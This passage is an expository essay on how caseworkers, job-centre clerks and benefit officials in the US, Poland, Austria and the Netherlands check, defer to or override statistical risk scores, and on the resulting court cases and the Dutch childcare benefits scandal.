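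The workers also cared mainly about whether a child was safe now, while the model predicted outcomes over the next two years. In one case that Cheng and colleagues observed, the score was 20 for a family that had many earlier reports and had used public mental health services more than fifty times. The screener wanted to screen the report out because the child was already in custody, so investigating the home would achieve nothing. In another case the score was only 11, but the screener recommended an investigation because of the combination of alleged drug use, young children, untreated dental problems and an earlier report of truancy.

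Such decisions probably reduced the racial gap without anyone intending it. Most staff believed the tool scored families too high if they had a lot of contact with public services, and too low if they did not. Visits to a private therapist, for example, don't appear in the county's data. Black families appear in those data more often than white families, so when staff discounted past contact with public services, they tended to lower the assessed risk of Black families in particular. One supervisor said the smaller gap was "not the intention, just the outcome". But five screeners said they deliberately considered whether racial bias had influenced the person who made the report.

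Staff may have been partly wrong about the tool. According to the county's documentation, for 45% of families, receiving public benefits was associated with a lower score, compared with similar families who received none. Other records, such as criminal history, could still have raised the scores of poor families. The smaller gap shows that workers were not just approving what the tool proposed. It does not prove that they made better decisions, because the true risk to children may differ between groups.

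### A randomised trial, and what workers said to each other

Studies of Allegheny County have to estimate what staff would have done under other conditions. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) compares real groups in a trial with a sample of 4,681. Teams of child-protection workers could consult an algorithm for some reported families, chosen at random, but not for the others. The algorithm rated a child's risk of entering foster care on a scale from 1 to 20. Workers could choose not to look at the score, or look at it and ignore it.

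Child injuries fell by 29% when workers had access to the algorithm. Hospital stays related to maltreatment also fell, especially among disadvantaged groups. These results are stronger evidence than the accuracy comparisons in Allegheny County, because injuries do not depend on the agency's own decisions the way foster care does.

The score used only past child-protection records, which the workers could already read, so it seems to have helped by changing what they paid attention to. Grimon and Mills found that workers with access to the algorithm looked more carefully at information that complemented the score. An agency that measured only how often workers agreed with the algorithm could easily miss this benefit.

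Access to the algorithm also reduced investigations of Black children, and racial disparities changed most clearly among children with low scores. Grimon and Mills suggest that a low score led workers to compare a Black child with other low-risk children instead of relying on a stereotype. They add that the result may not hold for agencies with different families or differently trained workers.

In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Wildeman and colleagues (2026) analysed word-for-word transcripts of caseworkers' discussions in Douglas County, Colorado. The caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores and disregarded those in the middle. When their decision differed from the score, they said that the algorithm relied too much on the past or on particular risk factors, or that it lacked context. They rarely changed a decision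 to match the score, though they showed no opposition to such tools in principle.

Their complaints resemble those of the staff in Allegheny County, and some are plainly correct. A model built on past records will miss something that a neighbour reported this morning. But Eiermann and colleagues describe the caseworkers as rationalising the differences. If workers reach a decision first and then look for a fault in any score that disagrees, they will discard correct scores along with wrong ones. The transcripts show how workers defend their decisions, but not whether the decisions were right.

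### Experiments outside the office

Selective adherence is the tendency to follow an algorithm's advice mainly when it agrees with what one already believes. It predicts different errors from automation bias. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested both in three experiments in the Netherlands, published in 2023 as *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*. Participants had to decide whether a school should keep employing a teacher. They received a prediction of the teacher's performance, along with evidence that cast doubt on it. The researchers told some participants that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from human experts.

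In the first experiment, the 605 participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm's advice than the experts' advice. The second, with 904 participants, had the same result, but participants followed advice from either source more readily when it matched a stereotype about the teacher's ethnic group. The 1,345 civil servants in the third experiment also did not follow the algorithm more than the experts, and they did not follow advice more readily when it matched a stereotype.

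These experiments test a narrower idea than automation bias in the usual sense. They show that participants did not trust a machine more than an expert who gave the same advice, but participants could still have followed bad advice from both. The third experiment is also hard to interpret because it took place shortly after a national scandal over childcare benefits had made discrimination by algorithm front-page news. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal had made civil servants more alert to bias. If so, the effect might fade. Civil servants may also have always been more careful than the general public, or they may have known what a good answer would look like.

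Ben Green and Yiling Chen's *Disparate Interactions* (2019) was less encouraging about human oversight. They asked people recruited online to predict how criminal defendants would behave before trial, and showed some of them an algorithm's prediction. Those who saw it still predicted less accurately than the algorithm alone. Participants were also poor at judging how accurate they or the algorithm had been. The algorithm's predictions tended to raise their estimates of risk for Black defendants and lower them for white defendants.

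In *Putting a Human in the Loop* (2024), Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova gave 292 participants a prediction task and let them take advice from either an algorithm or an equally accurate person. Participants chose the algorithm 66% of the time, and the share was 7 percentage points higher if they could adjust its recommendation afterwards. But they were least likely to adjust a recommendation when it was furthest from the truth, and having the option to adjust made their final decisions less accurate.

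These results look like the opposite of those in Allegheny County, where staff departed from the score more often when it was badly wrong. What people knew probably explains much of the difference. Green and Chen's participants had only a short written profile of someone they would never meet, and the algorithm had already used the same kind of facts, so they had no way to catch its mistakes. A call screener hears the caller's voice and can ask another question. Kawakami and colleagues point out that in much of the research on people working with algorithms, the algorithm has all the relevant information that the person has, and often more. The same difference in knowledge may help explain why the choice of model hardly affected who got in when Lee and colleagues tested scores in university admissions.

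The online participants were also amateurs with little at stake. Experiments like these can isolate a cause, but they are weaker evidence of how a trained official behaves when a child may be in danger. The field studies are more realistic but cannot isolate a cause, because several helpful conditions were present at once and nobody varied them separately.

### Conditions under which staff catch errors

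The most important condition for catching a wrong score is probably having information from outside the algorithm, since staff had it in every case where they did well. In one Allegheny case, the score seemed high mainly because the data included a father who was in jail and had no contact with the child. The screener knew this, and the county screened the report out despite the score. In another case, staff screened in a report with a low score because the caller had described a worrying relative who was visiting the family, and the data did not include the visit. Some parents in custody disputes report each other repeatedly, which raises the score, and a screener who has spoken to them can recognise the pattern.

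Staff also need time to look at this information. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite earlier research in which time pressure and complex tasks made people rely more on automated advice, and they believe it helped that screeners in Allegheny County had time to inspect the records. Staff may have little time to spare. Kawakami and colleagues watched two supervisors make 14 decisions with the tool in an hour and a half, or between six and seven minutes each. The supervisors could work this quickly partly because a screener had already gathered the facts and written them up. They also discussed difficult reports with colleagues across the room, which gave some decisions a further check.

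Screeners' experience of working without a score is harder to preserve. When the tool arrived, the screeners already knew how to assess a report without it. De-Arteaga and colleagues asked whether people hired later would be as good at spotting errors. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) studied a child abuse hotline and found that less experienced workers' decisions followed the scores more closely than senior workers' did. An agency could therefore slowly lose its ability to notice when the score is wrong. By the time of Kawakami's interviews, only seven of the thirteen staff said they had ever done their current job without the tool.

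Feedback was the weakest part of Allegheny County's arrangement. Supervisors who overrode a mandatory screen-in had to explain why in writing, which was supposed to encourage reflection and help the county improve the tool. They found writing the explanations tedious and usually heard nothing back. When staff did get a reply, they were often told why the score had been right. Some stopped commenting, and staff thought they disagreed with the tool less often than before.

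Staff had also heard that an analytics team met every month to discuss how often staff overrode the label. Nobody knew whether there was an acceptable number, but one supervisor was sure "someone's watching". Several admitted they sometimes followed the score against their own judgement. This makes the override figures harder to interpret, because a supervisor who investigates a family may agree with the score or may just want to avoid questions. A count of overrides also doesn't show which ones were mistakes; for that, staff would need to know what later happened to the children.

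Families could often correct a mistake that the staff had missed, for instance by explaining that a relative in the records had moved away years ago. But an Associated Press investigation published by the Pulitzer Center reported that families and their lawyers may not know the scores. A screener could tell them about the allegation and the facts in the file but not the score, and she would have had to guess at the reasons for it.

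## Sorting the unemployed in Poland and Austria

Staff in Allegheny County disagreed with the score often enough for researchers to study when and why they did so, but clerks in Polish job centres almost never disagreed with their program. From 2014 it sorted unemployed people into three profiles, and clerks changed the assigned profile in about 0.6% of cases, according to the figure usually cited. This suggests that clerks accepted the profiles without much scrutiny, but it could also mean that the program was usually right. Austria's employment service developed a similar system and promised that its counsellors would make the final decision. The Austrian system's method is much better documented, so it is possible to work out what a counsellor could have known about a single case.

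### Three profiles in Poland

The Polish labour ministry introduced profiling in May 2014. Niklas, in *Profiling the unemployed*, explains that job centres were trying to become more efficient after the financial crisis, partly by giving people more individual advice. A clerk asked the jobseeker questions from the computer and entered the answers. According to Privacy International's *Poland profiles unemployed to determine access to job search assistance*, the program sorted people by their "readiness" to work, where they lived, any disability and other data.

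The profile determined what help the job centre could offer. People in the first profile mostly got job offers and advice, since the program rated them as close to finding work. People in the second could get the widest range of help, including training. The third was for people the program rated as hardest to place. *Changing social citizenship through information technology* puts about 33% of the unemployed in this group, which the system described as lacking "employment potential". The rules excluded them from most programmes, and they could not appeal. If a man in the third profile asked for a training course, the clerk might have to refuse even if she thought it would get him a job.

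The clerk saw the questions, the answers and the resulting profile, but the ministry did not publish how the answers determined the profile. She could therefore tell the jobseeker which profile he had and what it allowed, but not why he had it. Asking why could even harm him. *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria* (Allhutter et al., 2020) cites a 2015 study of the Polish system in which counsellors became more suspicious of people who asked how it had reached a decision.

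Clerks could change a person's profile but, if the usual figure is right, did so in only 0.6% of cases. Allhutter and colleagues give no percentage, but they also report that clerks hardly ever changed a profile. The usual explanations are that clerks had too little time, feared trouble with their supervisors if they made a mistake, and believed the program was more objective than they were.

Clerks may have disagreed with the program more often than the figure shows. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* describes large differences in how job centres used the system. In many places the computer's result was final, but elsewhere it was only one part of a wider assessment, and some decisions could be adjusted to suit the jobseeker. Clerks may also have adjusted the answers to get the profile they wanted, as the designers of the Allegheny tool feared its users would. The statistics would then count them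 as agreeing with the program.

The designers also had some discretion. Mazur compared the profiling algorithm with the law behind it and found discrepancies far beyond what was needed to turn the statute into code, which pointed to political decisions. The algorithm's operating principles affected who received public services, but they had not gone through the normal legislative process.

Poland's commissioner for human rights challenged the profiling of unemployed people, and in June 2018 the Constitutional Tribunal ruled that parliament had to specify in a statute which personal data profiling could use, and that a minister's regulation was not enough. The government chose to scrap profiling instead of giving it a new legal basis, and the system ended in 2019. The tribunal did not decide whether the profiles were accurate or whether clerks had really considered them.

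### How the Austrian model worked

Austria's public employment service, the Arbeitsmarktservice (AMS), began developing its system in 2016 and testing it in late 2018. The system was officially named the Labour Market Opportunities Assistance System (AMAS), but most people called it the AMS algorithm. In a leaflet, *AMAS Arbeitsmarktchancen-Assistenzsystem* (2019), the labour ministry (BMASGK) said that the model suggests a group for each client and promised that an outside research institute would observe its introduction.

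The company that built the model described it in *Das AMS-Arbeitsmarktchancen-Modell* (Holl, Kernbeiß and Wagner-Pinter, 2018). The model used logistic regression, a statistical method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome from a set of facts. The facts included age, sex, citizenship, education, health, care duties, occupation, recent career and the local labour market. The estimates were based on how often people with particular characteristics had found work in the past.

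It estimated two probabilities for each person, and these determined the group:

- High chances: more than a 66% probability of at least 90 days of unsubsidised work within seven months.
- Low chances: less than a 25% probability of at least 180 days of such work within two years.
- Middle: everyone else.

The AMS intended to spend less on people with high chances, who would probably find work anyway, and to concentrate its resources on the middle group. People with low chances would go to a separate counselling service. Allhutter and colleagues describe a general reduction in support for this low group. However, PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22* reports that the court in the later litigation found the group still had access to 90–95% of support measures, but not to expensive specialised training.

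The plan assumed that expensive programmes did little for people in the high and low groups. But a person's chance of finding work is different from how much help would improve it. Suppose a course raises one woman's chance from 20% to 35% and another's from 50% to 55%. The first woman has worse prospects but gains three times as much. *Algorithmic Profiling*, an evaluation published by the Austrian economic research institute WIFO, found no systematic evidence that programmes worked less well for people with low predicted prospects than for those with medium prospects. It concluded that moving resources from the low group to the middle would not improve efficiency as expected. A counsellor could therefore have accepted an accurate estimate and still sent the client to the wrong kind of help.

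### One jobseeker and one changed fact

Holl and colleagues published one of the model's equations as an example. It estimates the short-term chance for a person who has just become unemployed and has a complete record for the previous four years. It starts with 0.10 and adds or subtracts a fixed number, called a coefficient, for each fact that applies. If the total is *s*, the estimate is 1 / (1 + e^−s), which always lies between 0 and 1.

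Take a 35-year-old Austrian woman who has completed an apprenticeship and works in services. She lives in a district with the most favourable type of labour market. In the past four years she has worked at least three-quarters of the time and has been unemployed once, for less than six months. She has no health impairment, has not taken part in any AMS programme and has no care duties. Her total is:

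0.10 − 0.14 (female) − 0.13 (aged 30 to 49) + 0.28 (apprenticeship) + 0.65 (unemployed in one of the four years) = 0.76

This gives a chance of 68.1%, which puts her in the high group. If she has care duties, the equation subtracts another 0.15. Her total falls to 0.61 and her chance to 64.8%, so she moves to the middle group. Holl and colleagues rounded the coefficients to two decimal places, but the rounding is too small to move her across the 66% threshold.

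The table shows what happens when one fact at a time differs from the original record.

| Change to her record | Total | Estimated chance | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.76 | 68.1% | High |
| She has care duties | 0.61 | 64.8% | Middle |
| She took an AMS training course | 0.55 | 63.4% | Middle |
| She has a degree instead of an apprenticeship | 0.49 | 62.0% | Middle |
| She has no earlier spell of unemployment | 0.11 | 52.7% | Middle |
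| She has a health impairment | 0.09 | 52.2% | Middle |
| She is a man | 0.90 | 71.1% | High |
| She is a man with care duties | 0.90 | 71.1% | High |

The example equation estimates only the short-term chance of work, and a different equation determines who falls into the low group. But someone with at least a 50% chance of three months' work within seven months is very unlikely to have less than a 25% chance of six months' work within two years.

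The last row is the same as the one above it because the model counted care duties only for women. The head of the AMS justified this by saying care duties had a minimal effect on men's prospects in the data. A mother with this record therefore has an estimate 6.3 points lower than a father with the same record and children.

Other results are surprising too. An earlier spell of unemployment raises the woman's estimate by more than 15 points, perhaps because many people with such records do seasonal work and return to it quickly. A training course lowers it, but the AMS may have sent people on courses because they were already having trouble finding work, so the lower estimate does not show that the courses did harm. In *Arbeitsmarktchancen Assistenz-System*, her training slides for counsellors, Marte-Huainigg (2020) stressed that the model showed correlations, not causes.

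Critics objected most strongly to the deduction for being female. Its effect on a woman depended on which threshold she was near. In the example, care duties would probably get the woman more help, because they move her into the group on which the AMS wanted to spend most. But a similar deduction could move a woman near the 25% threshold into the low group, where she could lose access to an expensive course. Holl and colleagues' figures suggest that women more often gained help than lost it, at least among people with complete records at the start of unemployment. The high group contained 21% of the women and 39% of the men, while the low group contained 5% of the women and 3% of the men.

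People with incomplete records were much more likely to be placed in the low group. It included 31% of the cases with a "migration background" after six months of unemployment, and 29% of those with fragmented careers in Vienna at the start. Allhutter and colleagues argue that the system could therefore reinforce existing disadvantages. If people in these groups got less help and stayed unemployed, their records would lower the estimates for similar people when the AMS next updated the model.

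### What the counsellor could tell her

A counsellor who saw only the word "middle" would have been in much the same position as the caseworker with the housing band. The counsellor could have told the woman that people with records like hers had been less likely to find work quickly than people in the high group, but not that her care duties had put her in the middle group instead of the high one.

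Marte-Huainigg's slides show that AMS counsellors saw both percentages as well as the group. The counsellor could tell the woman in the example that her chance was about 65% and that the high group began at 66%. For most clients, the screen also showed a short text listing characteristics that were especially relevant among people with similar careers. Marte-Huainigg warned that these characteristics were not the cause of the classification, though a counsellor who saw care duties in the text might assume they were. About 30% of clients got no text, because the AMS provided it only for people with complete records. These were young people, recent migrants and people with fragmented careers, and the last two groups had an unusually high risk of a low classification.

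With the equation, the counsellor could have told the woman that she would be at 68% without the entry for care duties, which would have given her something to dispute. The AMS inferred care duties partly from birth notifications and childcare allowance, and the entry lasted fifteen years. A woman with a fourteen-year-old whose grandparents lived next door had the same deduction as a woman with a baby and no help. The first woman could explain her situation to a counsellor who knew that it mattered.

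The system used 96 equations, depending on the length of unemployment, the completeness of the person's record, and whether the estimate was for the short or the long term, so the published equation would not have been enough for every client. Marte-Huainigg's slides include a 42-year-old electrical technician from Salzburg with a higher qualification, who had been unemployed for between nine and twelve months. He lived in one of the best regions for finding work, but his short-term chance was only 25% and his long-term chance 36%. The published equation cannot reproduce these figures because it applies only at the start of unemployment. Counsellors could look up the data behind an individual case, and each regional office had an AMAS representative who could check whether a result was plausible.

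The counsellor also had information that the model did not use, such as the client's motivation, debt, addiction or housing. The model also put school-leaving certificates and university degrees in a single education category. An AMS guideline required counsellors to discuss the client's chances with her and to record any disagreement. Counsellors could then enter a different group and give their reasons. But Allhutter and colleagues doubt that they would have had time for this, since appointments were already short and the system was supposed to save money.

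The promise that the counsellor had the last word also had exceptions. AMS rules put everyone under 18 in the middle group and anyone with a firm job offer in the high group, whatever the counsellor thought. Clients at risk of a low classification had a separate "perspective check", whose result could override the counsellor's classification. A less obvious limit came from the 2020 performance targets, which managers watched and which used only the group that the computer had calculated. One target measured how well training worked for people in the middle group. A counsellor who moved a client from low to middle could change how the AMS treated the client, but if the client then found a job after a course, this success would not count towards the target.

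### Five years in court

Counsellors would have had to use the system from 1 January 2021. In August 2020 Austria's data protection authority banned it from that date unless the AMS could show a suitable legal basis. The authority argued that the model created new information about people, which required explicit permission in a statute. It also argued that the system breached Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. Only internal guidelines gave counsellors the final decision, and the authority thought some might simply adopt the computer's result.

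The Federal Administrative Court lifted the ban in December 2020. It accepted that the model only provided information and that counsellors would decide. It treated the danger that counsellors would routinely accept the model's output as a separate matter. Because the authority had banned the processing as unlawful, the court did not need to examine whether the AMS had done enough to prevent misuse.

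In December 2023, Austria's highest administrative court annulled this decision (Verwaltungsgerichtshof, *Ro 2021/04/0010-11*). Earlier that month, the EU's Court of Justice had ruled in a case about the credit agency SCHUFA that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if the score plays a decisive role in what happens next. The lower court now had to examine how much the estimate would influence counsellors.

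The court decided for the AMS again on 1 September 2025. According to PPC Land, it found that counsellors were "authorized or even obliged to deviate" from the computer's result when their own assessment differed. A personal interview always came first, the AMS had trained counsellors to look for facts the model lacked, and the program could not overwrite a correction. The AMS also monitored how often counsellors changed results, so that it could intervene if they accepted them routinely.

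The court was also impressed that counsellors could see detailed explanations of the classifications. This is hard to reconcile with Marte-Huainigg's warning that the explanatory texts did not give the cause. However, the AMS planned to revise the texts before July 2020, and the court may have considered a later version. The court saw no sign that counsellors would simply follow the estimate. But the compulsory system had never started, so the evidence was mostly about instructions, training and safeguards. It showed that the AMS had given counsellors the authority to disagree. That authority is important, but the evidence did not show how often counsellors would have used it when they were busy.

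The victory had no practical effect. VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* reported that the AMS had already had to delete all the data and that the project was over.

### What a low override rate means

Polish clerks changed only 0.6% of profiles. If they left the rest alone because those were correct, the program was right at least 99.4% of the time. The Austrian model was much less accurate. Holl and colleagues report that its predictions for people with complete records at the start of unemployment were correct for 80% of the high group and 85% of the low group. If the Polish program was also wrong about 15% of people, it would make 150 mistakes among 1,000 jobseekers, and clerks would change six profiles. Even if all six changes were correct, the clerks would miss 96% of the mistakes.

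This comparison is a little unfair to the clerks, because a prediction can turn out wrong even if nobody could have known at the time. If 100 people each have a 15% chance of finding work, about 15 of them will find it, but a counsellor may not know which ones. She should override the result only if she knows something that changes the estimate. A low override rate could therefore mean that clerks had nothing to add, rather than that they deferred to the program or that it was accurate. But this is unlikely to explain the whole Polish figure. The clerks met the jobseekers and could ask about their plans, and in Allegheny County supervisors with information of their own overrode 21% of the mandatory labels. The two rates are not directly comparable, since the American label applied only to the highest scores, but the gap is very large.

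It is also unclear what would have made a Polish profile "right". Researchers could compare the predictions behind the Austrian groups with what happened later. A Polish profile decided what help someone could get, so the best test would be whether people did better with that help than they would have with something else. Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska point out in *Czy algorytmy wprowadzają w błąd?* that restricted access to such algorithms makes it difficult to assess their credibility. The clerks had even less information, so if they assumed that the profiles were sound, they were relying on supposed rationality.

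Deference is the more likely explanation for most of the Polish figure, although some clerks may have signed against their own judgement, as several staff in Allegheny County admitted doing. More training in questioning the program would not help such clerks much, but a manager who accepted reasonable overrides might.

A target for overrides would not have solved the problem either, because AMS counsellors could have met it by changing a few borderline results each month. It would be better to hide the program's result in a random sample of cases until the counsellor has recorded her own assessment. If she then agrees with the program nearly every time, the low override rate does not come from deference, though she and the program could still share the same prejudices. If she often disagrees when she cannot see the result but almost never when she can, she is deferring to it.

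The AMS told Austria's ombudsman board that counsellors' own assessments of jobseekers were more pessimistic than the program's. It offered this as a point in the program's favour, and the counsellors may well have been too pessimistic, but it means that they and the program disagreed. If counsellors had accepted almost every result once the system was compulsory, many of them would have been signing assessments they disagreed with.

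## The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Clerks in Polish job centres did not know how a program had turned a jobseeker's answers into a profile. Similarly, Dutch officials who checked applications for childcare benefit received files that a model had rated as risky, but nobody told them why. These checks were part of a wider campaign against benefit fraud, in which the tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents and demanded back more money than many of them could pay. The Dutch government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

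### From the application to the official's desk

Childcare benefit covers part of the cost of registered childcare, and about 583,000 Dutch households receive it. The tax authority pays it in advance and works out the final amount afterwards. Families get the money when they need it, but they may have spent it before anyone notices a mistake in the application.

Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag* (2020), an investigation by the Dutch data protection regulator, describes how applications were processed. A computer calculated the benefit from the parents' data and drafted a decision. The system held back a small number of drafts for an official to check, some of them because of a program called the risk classification model. Once a month, it turned the remaining drafts into formal decisions and arranged the payments.

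The tax authority began using the model in 2013. Its staff trained it on examples of correct and incorrect applications. The model gave each new application a score from 0 to 1, which was higher the more the application resembled the incorrect ones. It used several dozen indicators, such as the distance between the family's home and the childcare centre. Each month staff received the 100 applications with the highest scores. The tax authority also described the process slightly differently, saying that staff checked every application that scored above 0.8 and then the highest-scoring ones below that. The head of the benefits department said the aim was to catch mistakes early, so that parents would not face large repayments at the end of the year.

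An official then reviewed the file by hand. She could check the family's data, phone the parents, write to them for documents or invite them to a service counter. If she accepted the application, the tax authority released the payment along with any back payments. Until then, the family might have to pay for childcare without the benefit.

The official saw the family's data, including the applicant's nationality, but not the indicators behind the score. The tax authority confirmed in writing that the official does not know why the system selects a case.

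Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes the model as a black box that could change how it worked without a programmer's instructions. But the regulator obtained eight scorecards dating from March 2016 to April 2019, each listing the indicators and their points. This suggests that staff retrained the model from time to time and kept the points fixed in between. If so, the tax authority could have shown the official which indicators had added most to a score.

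Knowing why a file was selected would have made her work easier. If a file had scored highly because the nursery was far from the family's home, she could have asked about the distance and closed the file. Without a reason, she had to look for anything that might be wrong, and a thorough search often finds something. Suppose one application in ten lacks a signature or a receipt. An official who checks 100 files will find about ten of these even if the model picked the files at random. The model will then seem to have worked, and an official who assumes there was a good reason for each selection will have little cause to doubt it.

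### How nationality entered the score

One of the indicators was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Not being Dutch raised the risk score, although the head of the benefits department said it was never enough on its own to produce a high score. On the scorecard for May 2018, the two answers were nine points apart, and how much this mattered depended on the points for the other indicators. The regulator could document the use of this indicator from March 2016 to October 2018, while the tax authority dated it back to 2013. Staff removed it after retraining showed that it no longer helped to predict errors.

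Nationality is partly relevant to eligibility for the benefit, because foreign citizens must be living in the Netherlands lawfully. But the model had no indicator for lawful residence. A Portuguese nurse who met every condition would get a higher score than a Dutch neighbour with an otherwise identical application. The regulator found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory.

The model distinguished Dutch applicants from Portuguese and Moroccan ones, though it did not distinguish between the latter two. This makes unconvincing the government's statement to Amnesty International that considering citizenship did not amount to using nationality as a risk factor.

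It counted Dutch citizens with a second nationality simply as Dutch, however. In January 2020, the tax authority still had second nationalities on file for 110,000 Dutch citizens, 3,400 of whom had applied for childcare benefit. Its fraud investigators looked up such data separately.

The official could not correct for an indicator she did not know about. She might have counted nationality twice, since it was also on her screen. The regulator did not have the facts either. In July 2017 the tax authority told it that there were no data on second nationalities and that nationality played no part in selecting applicants for extra checks. In April 2019 the head of the benefits department admitted that the first statement was wrong and the second incomplete.

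### From a missing signature to full repayment

An official's suspicion could ruin a flagged family because small mistakes led to large debts. Amnesty International reports that the tax authority could reclaim the whole benefit and stop future payments if the childcare contract was missing a signature, or if parents paid their own share of the costs late or incompletely.

Suppose a low-income family has childcare bills of €12,000 for the year, and the benefit covers 90%. The family receives €10,800 and owes the childcare centre the other €1,200, but pays only €1,000 of it. If the benefit is 90% of the €11,800 the centre received, the family was entitled to €10,620 and must repay €180. Under the strict reading of the law, it had to repay all €10,800. The benefit covers a third of the costs for high-income families, so one with the same bills would have had to repay about €4,000 for the same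 mistake.

Officials reviewing flagged files could also label parents as fraudsters, however small the error. If those parents had received more than €10,000 in a year, or had to repay more than €3,000, the tax authority assumed without checking that they had acted intentionally or with gross negligence. It then refused to let them repay in instalments. The family in the example would have crossed both thresholds. The tax authority treated the size of the debt as evidence of the parents' intent, although the debt was so large only because of the strict reading.

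The tax authority used the €3,000 threshold to deal more quickly with thousands of requests for payment plans. An official could have applied this rule by hand, without machine learning, and understood it fully without knowing whether the parents had meant to cheat.

Parents who asked what was wrong with their application often got no answer. According to Amnesty International, the tax authority consistently refused to clarify its decisions. The model's opacity cannot explain this, because an official who rejected an application knew which document was missing or which payment was late, even if she did not know why the file had reached her desk. She could have told the parents, and they could have looked for the document.

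### How much of the harm came from the model?

The algorithm was not the main cause of the scandal, though it is sometimes blamed for it. Even Amnesty International, whose report is about the model, calls it a "small but important" aspect of the scandal. The tax authority stopped using the model in November 2019 to free staff for a growing backlog of objections and complaints. At 100 files a month, officials would have received at most about 8,200 files from the model by then. By mid-2021, about 42,000 parents had come forward as victims. Even if every selected file had belonged to a different, wrongly accused family, the model would account for only about a fifth of them. This estimate is rough, because officials may have checked more than 100 files in some months and some of the 42,000 may not have been victims, but the gap is too large for these uncertainties to change the conclusion.

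Many families came under suspicion through the tax authority's fraud teams. One team, CAF, started in 2013, when the government was under pressure over a gang that had brought people from Bulgaria, registered them at Dutch addresses and collected benefits in their names. It looked for the organisers of such schemes and often suspected childcare businesses. It got its leads from the police, public health services and other tax departments. The tax authority told Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens that the team did not use the model to choose its cases, though it sometimes looked up the scores of people already under suspicion.

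Staff in these investigations discriminated without relying on an algorithm. After a fraud alert about 120 to 150 people of Ghanaian nationality, the tax authority investigated all 6,047 applicants with that nationality. Officials also called families with Caribbean roots an "Antillean nest". Managers had a financial reason to keep going, because the money recovered from alleged fraudsters had to cover the cost of the new detection methods.

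Under the childcare benefits statute, parents received the benefit before anyone had checked their claim, so some repayments were unavoidable. It was less clear that parents should have to repay the whole benefit because of a small shortfall in what they had paid. The Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, accepted that strict reading for years, and parents could do little in court by arguing that their debt was out of proportion to their mistake. In October 2019 it reversed its position and held that the tax authority could take account of what parents had actually paid. Since the statute had not changed, the strictness must have come largely from how officials and judges had read it.

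*Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), a parliamentary committee's report published in December 2020, criticised parliament and the courts as well as the government. A second parliamentary inquiry, into fraud policy more broadly, criticised a similarly wide range of institutions in 2024.

A proportionate reading of the law would probably have prevented more of the financial harm than abolishing the model. Without the model, the fraud teams would still have accused families, and a missing signature would still have cost them the whole benefit. With a proportionate reading, the family in the example would have owed €180 whatever its risk score. That change would not have dealt with the discrimination, since foreign citizens would still have had to prove their entitlement more often than Dutch citizens.

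### Resignation, fines and compensation

The repayments left some families bankrupt or deep in debt, and some lost their homes. Others suffered from stress and mental health problems, and relationships broke up. The repayments disproportionately harmed people with low incomes or an immigrant background. After resigning, the cabinet admitted that parents with a foreign or second nationality had been more likely to be investigated.

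The tax authority shut the model down permanently in July 2020 because it did not meet the requirements of European data protection law. In a letter to parliament, the junior finance minister, Staatssecretaris van Financiën (2021), recalled accepting the regulator's conclusions and leaving it to decide the consequences. The regulator fined the tax authority €2.75 million in 2021 for its use of nationality data and €3.7 million in 2022 for a separate blacklist of suspected fraudsters, but none of this money went to the families.

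The government promised at least €30,000 to every parent whom the tax authority had wrongly accused. By June 2021 about 19,000 of the 42,000 parents who had come forward had received this amount, or more if their losses were greater. The rest faced a long wait because the authorities involved did not cooperate well, politicians kept changing their demands, and the procedure was so complex that it was nearly unworkable. The government was still working through claims in 2025.

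Amnesty International objected that a fixed sum did not reflect individual circumstances and offered no redress for discrimination. But a flat payment is the quickest way to help people in urgent need. Officials had to reconstruct years of debts to work out what each family had lost, and parents had to wait while they did it.

### The human measure

The scandal made a Dutch phrase, *menselijke maat* ("the human measure"), central to the debate about public administration. It usually means that officials should consider someone's circumstances and be able to make an exception when a rule would have absurd results.

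Officials had lost much of this freedom before they opened a flagged file, because from 2011 the government's fraud policy left them little room to adapt a measure to the family. An official could decide that parents looked like fraudsters but could not treat a missing signature as unimportant. In 2020 parliament added to the benefits law a hardship clause of the kind Bovens and Zouridis had recommended, so that officials could depart from the rules in cases of serious unfairness.

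Many Dutch scholars called for a more individual and humane approach to administration. Ranchordas (2024), in *The Invisible Citizen in the Digital State*, argues that this is not enough. She agrees that the officials in the scandal had become mere gatekeepers, without the resources or instructions they needed to deal with people properly. But she thinks making many exceptions would be unrealistic and would conflict with consistency, efficiency and the rule of law. If each official decides when to forgive a missing signature, two families with the same problem may get different results.

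The scandal gives her argument some support. Officials who spoke of an "Antillean nest" might not have used wider discretion to help the families who needed it most. A general rule of proportionate repayment was the best remedy for the family that owed €180, and it would have protected every family in that position, including those too frightened or ashamed to plead with an official.

Ranchordas would rather build protection into the system from the start. She proposes assessing its effects on human rights before it is used and giving people a way to contest automated results. An agency could also check a result with a second program or a separate investigation. She also wants a right to human contact, meaning a careful and meaningful exchange, though not personal treatment in every case. In her view, a decision may be unfair even if the agency followed the right procedure, when officials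 merely "stamped" the outcome of an investigation based mainly on a risk assessment.

Her proposals are closer to the human measure than they first appear. A meaningful exchange requires an official who has time to listen and can change the result. General rules will also miss some cases, such as a parent who was in hospital when the payment was due. The main disagreement is over how often officials should need to make exceptions. The scandal suggests that if they need to make them constantly, the rule should change.

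In 2024 Ranchordas wrote that the promised reforms were still to come. In May 2026 a commission urged a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because of the risk of discrimination, according to NL Times' *recipients of childcare benefits with dual nationality*.

### Algorithm registers and Avola

Dutch public bodies have also begun to publish more about the algorithms they use. The national algorithm register is a public website meant to help citizens, their advocates, journalists and supervisors learn about these systems and check what the government is doing. Some cities have their own registers. If the tax authority had published an honest entry for the risk classification model in 2013, someone outside the authority might have noticed the citizenship indicator years earlier.

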